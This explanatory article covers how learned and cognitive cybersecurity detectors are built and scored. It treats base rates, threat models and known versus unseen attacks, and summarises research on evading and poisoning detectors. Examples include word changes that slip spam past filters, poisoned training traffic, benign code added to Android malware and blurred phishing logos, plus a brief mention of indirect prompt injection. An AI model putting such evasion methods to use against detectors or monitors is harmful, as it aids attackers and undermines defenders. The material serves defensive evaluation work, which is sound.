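# Testing learned cybersecurity detectors against known and unknown attacks

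## What are learned and cognitive security systems, and how are they scored?

A learned detector is software that separates malicious program files, network packets, emails or web addresses from harmless ones, using a rule fitted to many labelled or past examples. Older security tools rely on signatures, which are fixed patterns that an analyst wrote down after seeing an attack. A signature catches little besides that attack, so organisations deploy learned detectors hoping they will also catch attacks that have no signature yet. A cognitive security system combines sensor data with knowledge drawn from text, such as threat reports, and reasons over both. Both kinds of system are hard to test, mainly because attackers change their methods once a defence starts to catch them.

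### From item to alarm

*Machine Learning for Computer Security Detection Systems*, a guide by Beaugnon and Chifflier from the French national cybersecurity agency, describes the usual way to build a learned detector. The builder first converts each item into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, because standard learning algorithms cannot take a raw file. Someone then labels a set of items as malicious or benign, and a training algorithm fits a model to the labelled features. Most models give each new item a score, usually the probability that it is malicious, and the system raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The organisation's security staff choose the threshold, and if they lower it, they catch more attacks but get more false alarms.

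*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trains a malware detector that follows this recipe closely. Its dataset contains 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. For each Windows program, the code computes 2,568 numbers without running the program. These include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, whether any of 76 telling strings or patterns appear, what the file's headers contain, how many signing certificates it carries and whether any is self-signed. Another 88 of the numbers record errors and warnings from a standard library that parses the file, since malware packed or modified after compilation often does not parse correctly. The model is LightGBM, an algorithm that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. At a threshold where 1% of harmless files set off an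 alarm, the detector caught 94.48% of the malicious ones, on files that first appeared up to twelve weeks after the training data ended.

The labels behind that figure come from antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance. They discarded the files in between. Malware that every product still missed after a month would therefore be labeled benign, and if the detector caught it, that would be counted as a false positive.

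*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) presents a network intrusion detector that needs no labels and runs on hardware as small as a Raspberry Pi. For every packet, it computes 23 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines, such as packet sizes, packet rates and the gaps between packets. It computes each statistic over five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute, which gives 115 features. The model consists of autoencoders, small neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic reconstructs unfamiliar traffic less accurately than normal traffic, so its reconstruction error can serve as a score. This error is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the input values and their reconstructions. Kitsune gives each small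 group of correlated features its own autoencoder and feeds all their errors to a last one, whose error is the final score. The threshold is the largest final score seen during training, multiplied by a sensitivity factor that the user sets.

The malware detector models malware, whereas Kitsune models only what is normal on one network. In principle, Kitsune can therefore flag an attack that nobody has an example of, but it will also flag unusual but harmless traffic. The method also assumes that the training traffic is clean. If an intruder was already active during training, Kitsune would learn the intruder's traffic as normal, and that traffic could also raise the threshold.

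### Systems that also read

Both of these detectors judge an item by its numbers alone, while a human analyst also reads the news. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft published a bulletin about a flaw in SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol. By mid-May, the WannaCry ransomware, a program that encrypts its victims' files, was spreading through that flaw, and it infected more than two hundred thousand computers. *Cognitive Techniques for Early Detection of Cybersecurity Events* (Narayanan, Ganesan and colleagues, 2018) argues that the warning was public for two months but got lost among bulletins, blogs and forum posts. The group, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, built a prototype that uses such text. The conference version, *Early Detection of Cybersecurity Threats Using Collaborative Cognition*, calls it a cognitive assistant because it reports to a human analyst, who handles the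 response.

The assistant has three kinds of input. The first is text, in a structured exchange format or plain prose, from which a trained program extracts the names of attacks, tools and flaws. The second is sensor data from Snort, a widely used network intrusion detector, and from small agents on each machine that monitor files and running processes. The third is rules written by human experts. A conversion module translates everything into one shared vocabulary, the Unified Cybersecurity Ontology, and stores it in a knowledge graph, a web of simple facts such as "WannaCry uses malformed SMB packets". A reasoner then applies the rules to the graph. One rule reports an attack when the same network address is linked to several stages of the "kill chain", Lockheed Martin's seven-step description of an intrusion, from scouting the target to acting on it. Learning plays a smaller part here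 than in the malware detector, since the final inference uses rules that people wrote.

Narayanan and colleagues tested the prototype on a network of three machines: an attacker, a freshly installed Windows 7 victim, and a master node that ran the reasoning. They wrote their own ransomware to resemble WannaCry. The graph already held two facts taken from text, that WannaCry is ransomware and that it uses malformed SMB packets. During the attack, Snort reported a port scan, malformed packets and downloads from unknown addresses, while the agents reported changes to many sensitive files and high processor use. Each of these has innocent explanations. For example, a bad connection can also produce malformed packets, and users edit their own files. The reasoner combined the reports with the two facts from text and inferred that a WannaCry attack was under way, and the dashboard showed an alert.

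This demonstration shows little more than that the parts fit together. The designers wrote both the defence and the single attack, which they modelled on the one described in the text. They report no trial on ordinary traffic, so there is no false-positive rate, and one success does not give a detection rate. *A review of knowledge graph application scenarios in cyber security* (2022) likewise found an architecture and no further data. The aim was to detect attacks, ideally before the exploit begins, but the evidence in the demonstration included file changes and processor load caused by the encryption itself. A system that reads public text will also take in whatever an attacker publishes there.

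Researchers now use large language models for much of this reading and joining. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) surveys 119 records on software that filters security alerts, ranks them, links related ones and, most recently, generates explanations and context. Its research agenda still uses the older name, "Cognitive Security Operations Centers". A typical task is first-level triage, where an analyst closes each alert or passes it up for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which a language-model agent starts from one alert and searches a live log system for evidence before it decides. The agent starts work only after a detector raises an alert, so attacks that the detector misses never reach it.

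Early results look good, but the samples are small. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alerts in two test sets while keeping high accuracy on the true ones. One set held 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. The other held 35, five of them real, so missing one would lower the detection rate from 100% to 80%.

### Splitting the data

A detector's score on the items it learned from is a poor measure of how it will perform on new ones, because a model with enough freedom can memorise its training data. Evaluators therefore divide their data into three sets. The algorithm fits the training set, and the builder uses the validation set to choose between models, features and thresholds. The test set is kept out of both steps and used once, to score the finished detector. Beaugnon and Chifflier, who use only the first two sets, describe building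 a detector as a loop of training, looking at the validation results, changing something and training again. A separate test set is needed because each pass through this loop fits the detector slightly to the validation data.

Where data are scarce, many researchers use k-fold cross-validation. With 10,000 emails and k = 10, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Shuffle the emails and cut them into ten parts of 1,000.
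2. Train a detector on nine parts and score it on the tenth.
3. Repeat with a fresh detector until each part has served as the test part once.
4. Average the ten scores.

Each email is tested exactly once, by a detector that did not train on it, and the spread of the ten scores gives some idea of how much a score depends on the random split. But shuffling mixes later attacks into the training data for detectors tested on earlier ones, so the average score can overstate how well a detector will do on future emails.

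### The measures

A malicious test item is a true positive if the detector flags it and a false negative if it does not. A harmless item is a false positive if the detector flags it and a true negative if it does not. The usual measures are ratios of these four counts.

- The detection rate, also known as recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
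- Precision is the share of alarms that are real.
- F1 combines precision (P) and detection rate (D) into one number, 2PD / (P + D), which is high only when both are.

All four depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Joyce and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9949 in one place and 0.9969 in another for their malware detector, and either figure makes malware detection seem nearly solved.

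### Why a 1% false-positive rate can be terrible

Suppose a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate checks 1,000,000 network flows, 100 of which are malicious. A flow is one exchange of packets between two machines.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The analysts get 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, so precision is about 1% and F1 is about 0.02. Accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly, is 99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its current value.

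This is the base-rate problem. If a share b of all items is malicious, the detection rate is D and the false-positive rate is F, then

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

When b is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is also very small. Half of the EMBER2024 test set is malicious, so a 94.48% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate gives a precision of about 99% there. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, the same detector with the same two rates would have a precision below 1%.

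Beaugnon and Chifflier give a milder example, in which a detector examines 10,000 items, ten of them malicious, and catches eight of the ten while raising ten false alarms. The false-positive rate is 0.1%, but 55% of the alarms are false. They recommend reporting the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision. A security team can use it to see how much of its time is wasted, and can compute it from the alarms it has checked. Computing the false-positive rate requires the total number of harmless items, which nobody knows in live operation.

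AUROC does not account for how many malicious and harmless items there are, because it compares one of each at a time. Joyce and colleagues also ran their detector on some 6,300 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first, mixed with 303,000 harmless ones. The AUROC was still 0.9542, but the area under the curve of precision against detection rate was 0.5722, down from 0.9971 on the ordinary test set. Part of that drop comes from harder files and part from the changed mix, and most of it would not have been visible from the AUROC alone.

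### Opponents who respond

All these figures treat the malicious items as fixed. In evasion, however, an attacker changes a malicious item so that a trained detector lets it pass. In poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data from which a system learns or draws its knowledge. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, separates the two by whether the attacker can manipulate only the items that the finished detector will see or the training data too. A system like the Maryland assistant requires a slightly broader definition of poisoning, because a false report on a blog enters the knowledge graph without altering any training set.

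Biggio and Roli use spam to illustrate the reactive cycle that attackers and defenders usually follow. The attacker studies the defence and gets round it, and the designer studies the attack and patches the defence only after the attack has succeeded. Spam filters learned which words mark spam, so spammers misspelled those words and added innocent ones. Around 2005 they moved the whole message into an attached picture, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam pictures and software that extracts text from images. Spammers added noise to the pictures to defeat both, and researchers then trained new detectors on the images' visual features.

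The proactive cycle takes place before deployment. The designer lists the threats that matter for the system, simulates the corresponding attacks, adds countermeasures where the damage warrants them, and repeats the process. Biggio and Roli favour this approach because a reactive designer cannot prevent an attack that has never occurred before. However, a proactive designer can prevent such an attack only if they thought to simulate it. For example, testing a 2004 spam filter against every misspelling and padding word would not have protected it against spam sent as images.

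## What does a threat model for a detector specify?

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, which designers have to decide before they can simulate attacks. A claim that a detector is secure holds only under those assumptions. For example, "this filter catches 90% of spam" might refer to last year's archive, or to messages from spammers who know every weight in the filter and may change up to twenty words per message. A filter could easily catch 90% of the spam in the archive but miss that target against those spammers.

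### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) presents a widely used framework with four parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The designer chooses the first three. The framework assumes a rational attacker who picks the strategy that best serves the goal, so the designer can work out the strategy from the other three parts, often by solving an optimisation problem.

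The attacker's goal covers the harm they want to do and how selective they are about the victim. An integrity violation gets something malicious past the detector, an availability violation keeps legitimate users out, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information from the detector. Each can target a few specific items or be indiscriminate. Biggio and colleagues write the goal as a quantity to maximise. For an indiscriminate integrity violation, this can be the share of malicious items that the detector misses (one minus the detection rate).

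The attacker's knowledge may include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the detector, such as its verdicts on files that the attacker submits. To describe the attacker's capability, the designer has to state whether the attacker can change the training data or only the items that the finished detector will see, whether they can change the proportion of malicious items, how many items they control, and which features they can alter and by how much. These limits depend on the application, since some features cannot change independently and an altered malicious item must still work as an attack.

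Much of this goes back to a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 and others later extended. Its three axes are the type of violation, how targeted the attack is, and the attack's influence. The influence axis separates poisoning, which the taxonomy calls a causative attack, from evasion, which it calls an exploratory attack. Biggio and Roli later added a distinction between attackers who want one particular wrong answer and those who will accept any wrong answer. This distinction makes no difference for a detector with only two possible outputs, but it can matter for a system that also names the malware family.

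*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, keeps most of these ideas. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The life-cycle stage largely replaces the influence axis. The taxonomy keeps availability, integrity and privacy as goals, and adds supply-chain attacks and, for generative AI, misuse. It drops the separate axis for how targeted an attack is, although it still lists "targeted poisoning" as an attack.

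The division by system type is useful because a malware detector is predictive AI, while a cognitive security system may contain a language model, which is generative AI. For generative AI, NIST lists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will later read, under availability, integrity and privacy. Such overlaps are common, and model poisoning appears under three headings for predictive AI alone. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises the overlaps as a practical obstacle and groups attacks by technical method instead. For someone testing a detector, though, grouping by goal helps in choosing what to measure. Integrity attacks lower the detection rate, whereas an availability attack may raise the false-positive rate.

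### How much the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only a substitute or an estimate.

| Level | θ | What the attacker really has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f, w) | Everything |
| Limited, with surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The feature set and the kind of algorithm |
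| Limited, with a surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The feature set |
| Zero knowledge, in name | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Only substitutes and estimates |

An attacker with limited knowledge can collect similar data, perhaps label it with the target detector's outputs, and train a surrogate detector. They develop the attack on the surrogate and hope that it also works on the target. The surrogate-learner case also includes attackers who know the target's algorithm but find it too hard to optimise an attack against it directly.

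"Zero knowledge" is an inaccurate name, because even this attacker knows what the detector is for. Someone attacking a malware detector knows that it was trained on malicious and harmless programs, and so has a rough idea of D. They also need some idea of X. If the detector examines what a program does when it runs, adding code that never executes will not change the detector's output, and the attacker will learn nothing from the attempt. To make progress, they have to know or find out whether the detector examines a program's code or its behaviour.

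The tuple omits feedback, which was a separate item in the 2014 list. Two attackers with the same θ can pose very different threats if only one of them can submit ten thousand files and read a score for each, so a threat model should also state how many queries the attacker may make and what the detector returns.

Many papers describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box, which roughly mean perfect, limited and zero knowledge. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found that researchers use these terms inconsistently. One paper's gray-box attacker knew almost everything about the model except its training data, and another paper called a very similar attacker white-box. They recommend writing "perfect", "limited" or "zero" and naming the component that the knowledge concerns.

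### What an attack does to the data

To turn a threat model into a test, the designer has to work out which data the attack would change. Let x be an item's features and y its true class, either L for legitimate or M for malicious. The designer's own data follow a distribution p_D(x, y), which is the product of p_D(y), the share of each class, and p_D(x | y), the distribution of features within each class. Ordinary cross-validation assumes that future items will also follow p_D (the stationarity assumption). Biggio and colleagues instead let the training distribution, p_tr, differ from the test distribution, p_ts. Any part of p_tr or p_ts that the attacker cannot affect stays equal to the corresponding part of p_D.

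In the usual evasion attack, the attacker cannot touch the training data, the class shares or the legitimate items, so

- p_tr(x, y) = p_D(x, y),
- p_ts(y) = p_D(y),
- p_ts(x | L) = p_D(x | L).

Only the malicious test items change. If the attacker manipulates a share a of them, then

p_ts(x | M) = a · p_attack(x | M) + (1 − a) · p_D(x | M).

So at a fixed threshold, the expected false-positive rate stays the same, while the detection rate becomes a weighted average of the rates on manipulated and unmanipulated items. Suppose a detector catches 95% of ordinary malware and 20% of manipulated malware. If 30% of malware is manipulated, it will catch 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5% overall. A simulation can provide the 20%, but the 30% is a guess about how many attackers will manipulate their malware.

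A program builds the test set following the same structure. For each item, it draws a class according to p_ts(y), decides at random whether the item is manipulated, and picks an example from the matching pool. The legitimate and unmanipulated malicious pools come directly from the collected data. Any method of simulating the attack can supply the manipulated pool, so the realism of the test is limited by that method.

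### A spam filter, from threat model to test set

Biggio and colleagues apply this method to a designer choosing between eight spam filters. Each filter classifies an email only by which words it contains. Four use logistic regression and four use a linear support vector machine, two standard ways of learning a weight for each word. The filters use 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. The threat model is as follows.

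- Goal: get as much spam as possible past the filter, which is an indiscriminate integrity violation.
- Knowledge: the word list, the kind of decision rule, and every weight and threshold. With these in hand, the attacker would gain nothing from the training data or from feedback.
- Capability: alter any spam email, but no legitimate email and no training data. In each email the attacker may insert words typical of legitimate mail or disguise words typical of spam, up to a maximum of n_max words.

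The filter computes a score

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₀,

where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. It passes the email if the score is below zero. Because the score is a simple sum, the best strategy is easy to calculate: make the changes that lower the score most, until the limit is reached. Suppose "prize" has weight 2, "click" 0.5 and "meeting" −1, and w₀ is −1. A spam email containing "prize" and "click" scores 1.5. If the attacker may change only one word, inserting "meeting" lowers the score to 0.5, which is still spam, while disguising "prize" lowers it to −0.5, and the email gets through.

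The data came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails. Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails in date order, trained on the first half and tested on the second. For each value of n_max, they left the legitimate test emails unchanged and replaced every spam email with its worst-case version, which amounts to setting a = 1. They measured the area under the ROC curve only where the false-positive rate is at most 10%, because losing a legitimate email is much worse than letting a spam email in.

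With n_max = 0, the ordinary test, all eight filters performed about equally well, so a designer relying on that test could have chosen any of them. As n_max grew, their scores fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly held up best. The scores reached zero at between 30 and 50 changed words, depending on the filter. A score of zero means the filter caught no spam at any threshold within the 10% limit.

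The comparison between filters is more useful than the point at which they fail, because real spammers rarely know every weight and do not all optimise every message. The simulation also switched entries in a list of numbers without rewriting any emails. This is fairly safe here, since each switch corresponds to adding or disguising a word. But nobody checked whether the spam would still make sense to a reader after 50 changes, and the limit n_max is only a crude measure of whether it would.

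### Tampering with the training data

The same paper includes an attack on p_tr. The target is an intrusion detector that, like Kitsune, learns what is normal from traffic that its operators assume to be clean. It represents each packet by the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values, and a one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the normal packets. The attacker knows the features and the type of model, but not the existing training data or the model's parameters, and gets no feedback. The attacker can add packets to the training traffic, up to a share p_max of the total.

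In the simulation, the added packets had the same byte frequencies as the intrusions that the attacker planned to attempt later. Byte frequencies ignore the order of the bytes, so a harmless packet can have the same byte frequencies as an intrusion. Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on the added packets and 20,000 legitimate packets from one day. They then tested it on unaltered data, which consisted of 20,000 legitimate packets from the next day and 205 malicious ones.

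The setting γ controls how closely the detector's boundary follows individual training packets. On clean data, a tight boundary (γ = 0.5) did slightly better than a smooth one (γ = 0.01). Once about 1% of the training packets came from the attacker, the tight boundary did worse, while the smooth one barely changed until the share passed 30%. A test on clean data alone would therefore have favoured the more vulnerable detector. The right choice depends on whether an attacker could realistically supply 1% of the training traffic.

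### From changed numbers to working attacks

Both simulations worked in feature space, meaning on the numbers that a detector computes from an item. A real attacker works in problem space and has to produce an actual file, email or network traffic. An attack that is possible in feature space may therefore be impossible in practice. For example, the EMBER2024 malware detector's features include file size and byte frequencies, so adding even one short string to a program changes several numbers at once.

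*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes four constraints that such an attack has to satisfy. A function φ turns a real object z into its features x, so φ(z) = x. An attacker might find a change δ such that the detector accepts x + δ, but φ usually has no inverse for software, so the attacker can't directly turn x + δ back into a program. There may be no working program with exactly those features. The attacker therefore has to search among modifications to the real object that satisfy the four constraints.

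- **Available transformations.** The threat model lists the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code to an app without removing any.
- **Preserved function.** The altered item must still do what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this through a set of tests that both versions must pass.
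- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the item should take it for an ordinary member of its class. Checking this often requires human judges.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes must survive any cleaning that takes place before the model sees the item, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints usually changes other features. For example, an attacker who adds a call to a system function also has to supply valid arguments and import whatever the function depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features, η, so the altered program has features x + δ + η. The attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and it may help or hurt the attack.

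Two theorems connect the spaces. A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack succeeds within the limits the constraints place on the features. A feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can also produce every permitted feature change exactly while meeting all four constraints. That condition nearly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but rarely for software. A feature-space test can therefore exaggerate the danger. A search that finds no feature-space attack doesn't rule out real attacks either, because that would require proof that no permitted feature change succeeds.

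Pierazzi and colleagues use the constraints to criticise earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. One attack only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. A defender could remove the unused permissions before classification. Another attack may have changed what the apps did, which could explain why many stopped working.

Their own attack adds working pieces of code from harmless apps to malicious ones and removes nothing. They tested it against DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, and a hardened version of DREBIN, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The hardened version spreads its weights more evenly across features, so an attacker has to change more of them. The attack evaded both detectors and took a few minutes on average to produce each altered app.

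### How realistic should the attacker be?

Pierazzi and colleagues gave their attacker perfect knowledge of the detector, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if its opponents know how it works. A defence that depends on secrets fails if they leak. Biggio and Roli add that assuming perfect knowledge gives an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. In practice, a tester who builds a weak attack will underestimate that bound.

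This reasoning can produce threat models with very unlikely attackers. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) examines how much power an attacker could plausibly have over each part of the detector if they already control a machine inside an organisation's network and want to stay hidden.

| Part of the system | Plausible | Difficult or unrealistic |
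|---|---|---|
| Training data | No access | Reliable reading or writing |
| Features | Guessing some of them from expertise | Knowing all of them |
| Trained model | No knowledge | Knowing its internal settings |
| Feedback | None, or a few uncertain answers | Unlimited queries with clear answers |
| Manipulation | Changing real traffic | Changing feature values directly |

An attacker gets little feedback because alerts go to the administrators' console, which the attacker cannot see. The attacker might infer the detector's verdict if the system automatically blocks suspicious traffic, or might buy the same commercial product and experiment on it in private. Both take effort, and repeatedly probing the live system could expose the intruder. Yet at least 25 of the published attacks that Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues tabulate, including one tested on data from Kitsune, changed feature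 values directly.

They are also sceptical about poisoning a detector that retrains on live traffic, because the attacker cannot check whether their packets end up in the training set. The 2014 simulation assumed that the packets do get in. It still shows that an attacker who cannot see the training data could do serious damage if they were lucky, so whether to include this attack in the threat model depends on how much risk of failure the attacker can tolerate.

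Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, argue more broadly that real attackers mostly get by with methods that take less effort than computing gradients. Gradients measure how a model's score responds to small changes in its input, and many academic attacks use them to find the most effective change. The group presents three cases.

Facebook's spam defence looks for automated activity, suspicious accounts and abnormal behaviour before any model judges the content of a post. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which check caught it, and so does not get the yes-or-no answers from the model that many papers assume an attacker can see.

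The most direct evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake login pages built to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted web domains. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might have been built to fool the image classifiers. The tricks were simple, such as blurring the logo (23 pages), cropping (20) and leaving out the company's name (16). None of these tricks appeared to require gradients, though the researchers could not be certain how anyone made the pages.

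The final case was a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. Query counts, the usual measure of efficiency, leave out expertise and time. The winners, a team of two specialists, made the fewest queries but finished on day 42, while one person working alone took third place with 608 queries and had finished by day 12. Elapsed days are not a good measure of effort either, because the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals were doing.

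The group also reviewed all 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Just 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% never mentioned cost. The group concludes from this that a threat model should cover the whole system around the model and estimate costs for both attacker and defender. A defender would first ask whether the attack is worthwhile for the attacker, then how much damage it would do, and only then whether a countermeasure is worth its cost.

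The phishing sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, so reviewers would never have seen a page good enough to pass with high confidence. The study shows that crude tricks are common and sometimes work, but it cannot show that sophisticated ones are rare. An attacker's limited knowledge may also protect a detector less than it seems to. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues cite work by Song and Mittal, which found that attacks without inside knowledge come much closer to fully informed ones than earlier estimates suggested. Today's attackers may also use simple methods only because those still work, and may switch to sophisticated ones if defenders block them.

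Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, and their disagreement with the other side is mainly about priorities. But their phishing pages also expose a weakness in worst-case testing that has little to do with cost. A simulated attacker may know everything about a model but be allowed to make only tiny changes to an image. That attacker could never remove a logo, while a real phisher with no knowledge of the model can do it in seconds. A worst-case result covers only the capabilities in the threat model, so a detector can pass a test against a fully informed attacker and still fail against one who knows nothing about it.

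Arguments that an attack is too expensive also go out of date. In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an adversarial attack was engineering a tool that could produce varied attacks without obvious common traces, not the optimisation. AI systems that write and test code could reduce that cost, as well as the need for the specialist knowledge that decided the phishing competition. They would help less with access to the detector, since an intruder who gets no feedback would still have to guess, and too many probes could still give them away. The studies from 2022 cannot show how far costs have fallen by 2026, so a current threat model that excludes an attack as too expensive needs a recent cost estimate that accounts for the AI tools attackers can now use.

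## When is an attack known, and to whom?

A threat model covers what the attacker knows about the detector, which is separate from what the designer knows about the attack. The two are easy to confuse because the terms "black-box" and "zero-day" both suggest that someone lacks information. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little about the detector, whereas a zero-day attack is one the defender knows little about.

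How much an attacker knows about a detector is separate from how much the defender knows about the attack. In the spam-filter test by Biggio and colleagues, the simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter, and the filter's designer knew the attack because he had written it. The spammers who started image spam only had to know that filters read text, but designers had no defence ready. Someone who buys an old ransomware program and mails it to a million addresses may know nothing about the detectors it will meet, though many of them will have trained on that program. The worst case for a defender is an intruder who has stolen a copy of the detector and privately builds a new kind of attack against it. A test with a black-box attacker limits what the attacker knows about the detector, so it does not test whether the detector can handle new attacks, although papers sometimes present it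 that way.

It also matters who on the defender's side knows the attack. Before any poisoning, the intrusion detector that Biggio and colleagues studied had no intrusions in its training data, but its evaluators had a public collection of them, so they already knew intrusions that were new to the model. A cognitive security system can hold a description of an attack without any samples. For example, WannaCry was not fully unknown to the Maryland assistant, because its graph already held facts about the attack.

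### Four cases

Taking both the designer and the evaluator into account gives four cases:

- A known attack is of a kind present in the data or tests that the designer used.
- An altered known attack is a known attack that someone has modified to escape detection.
- An unseen attack family is a group of related attacks absent from training and tuning, though the evaluator has examples of it.
- An unanticipated attack is one that neither the designer nor the evaluator has thought of.

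Which case an attack falls into depends on the date and the designer's data as well as on the attack itself. Suppose a designer trained a filter on ordinary text spam in 2004. More text spam of the same kind would be a known attack, and the same messages with misspelled words would be altered known attacks. Image spam would have been unanticipated in 2004. By 2007, an evaluator could have tested the old filter on a collection of image spam, so image spam would have been an unseen family. Once the designer retrained the filter on those images, image spam would be a known attack, and images with added noise would be altered known attacks.

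Defenders try to discover new attacks sooner. Biggio and Roli describe honeypots, deliberately vulnerable online services that collect new spam and malware, and recommend retraining detectors often on what the honeypots catch. This turns unanticipated attacks into known ones, but only after someone has used them.

### A score for each cell

An evaluator can sort attack samples by whether the attack's family appeared in training or tuning and whether someone altered the attack to escape the detector. The examples in the table assume a filter trained on text spam that can also extract words from pictures.

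| | Unaltered | Altered to escape detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Family present** | Known attack: ordinary text spam | Altered known attack: text spam with misspelled words |
| **Family absent** | Unseen attack family: spam text inside a picture | Altered unseen family: the same picture with noise added |

Unanticipated attacks have no cell, because the evaluator has no samples to put in one.

Each cell needs its own score because detectors fail in each for different reasons. The score on known attacks depends mostly on how well the detector generalises to fresh samples of familiar kinds. The score on altered known attacks depends on how much an attacker must change an item to flip the verdict. Detection of an unseen family depends on whether it shares telling features with the training attacks or differs enough from harmless items. The filter in the table might catch its first picture spam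 because the words extracted from the picture are the usual spam words. Noise that defeats the extraction would then let the same spam through, so a detector can score well on an unaltered unseen family and still fail once attackers adapt to the detector.

A detection rate pooled over all attacks hides most of the difference in performance between known and unknown attacks. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the 900 known attacks in a test set, 60% of the 50 altered known attacks and 10% of the 50 attacks from unseen families. Its overall detection rate is 92.6%, and it would still be 92.1% if the detector missed every attack from the unseen families.

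Evaluators have long distinguished new attacks from altered versions of old ones. *Attack Development for Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Das, 2000) describes attacks built for a 1999 test of intrusion detectors by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA wanted to encourage systems that could detect new attacks. Some of the attacks were new that year. Others were stealthy versions of attacks from the 1998 test that give someone with an ordinary account full control of a machine. The detectors did poorly on both kinds.

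The boundary between the table's rows depends on what the evaluator calls a family. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, uses a public collection of labelled network traffic and withholds one family at a time from training. Zaro counts password guessing against file-transfer servers and against remote-login servers as one family, so both are withheld together. Withholding only the remote-login attacks would leave similar attacks in the training data and make the test much easier. But Zaro treats attacks that overload a server from one machine and from many machines as two families. Every detector caught the many-machine attacks when they were withheld, and Zaro suggests this is because their traffic resembles that of the single-machine attacks. "Unseen" is therefore a matter of degree, and an evaluator should list the related attacks that stayed in training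 as well as the families that were withheld.

### Three meanings of "zero-day"

In ordinary security usage, a zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the vendor has a patch for it, so the vendor has had zero days to fix it. A zero-day attack exploits such a flaw, regardless of what is in anyone's training data.

Research on learned detectors uses "zero-day" in at least two other ways. Zaro reserves it for attack families absent from training. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan and colleagues, 2021), which Zaro discusses, similarly tests detectors on attack classes withheld from training. Zaro also cites Alhussien and colleagues (2024), who use "zero-day adversarial attacks" for new evasive variants of known attacks.

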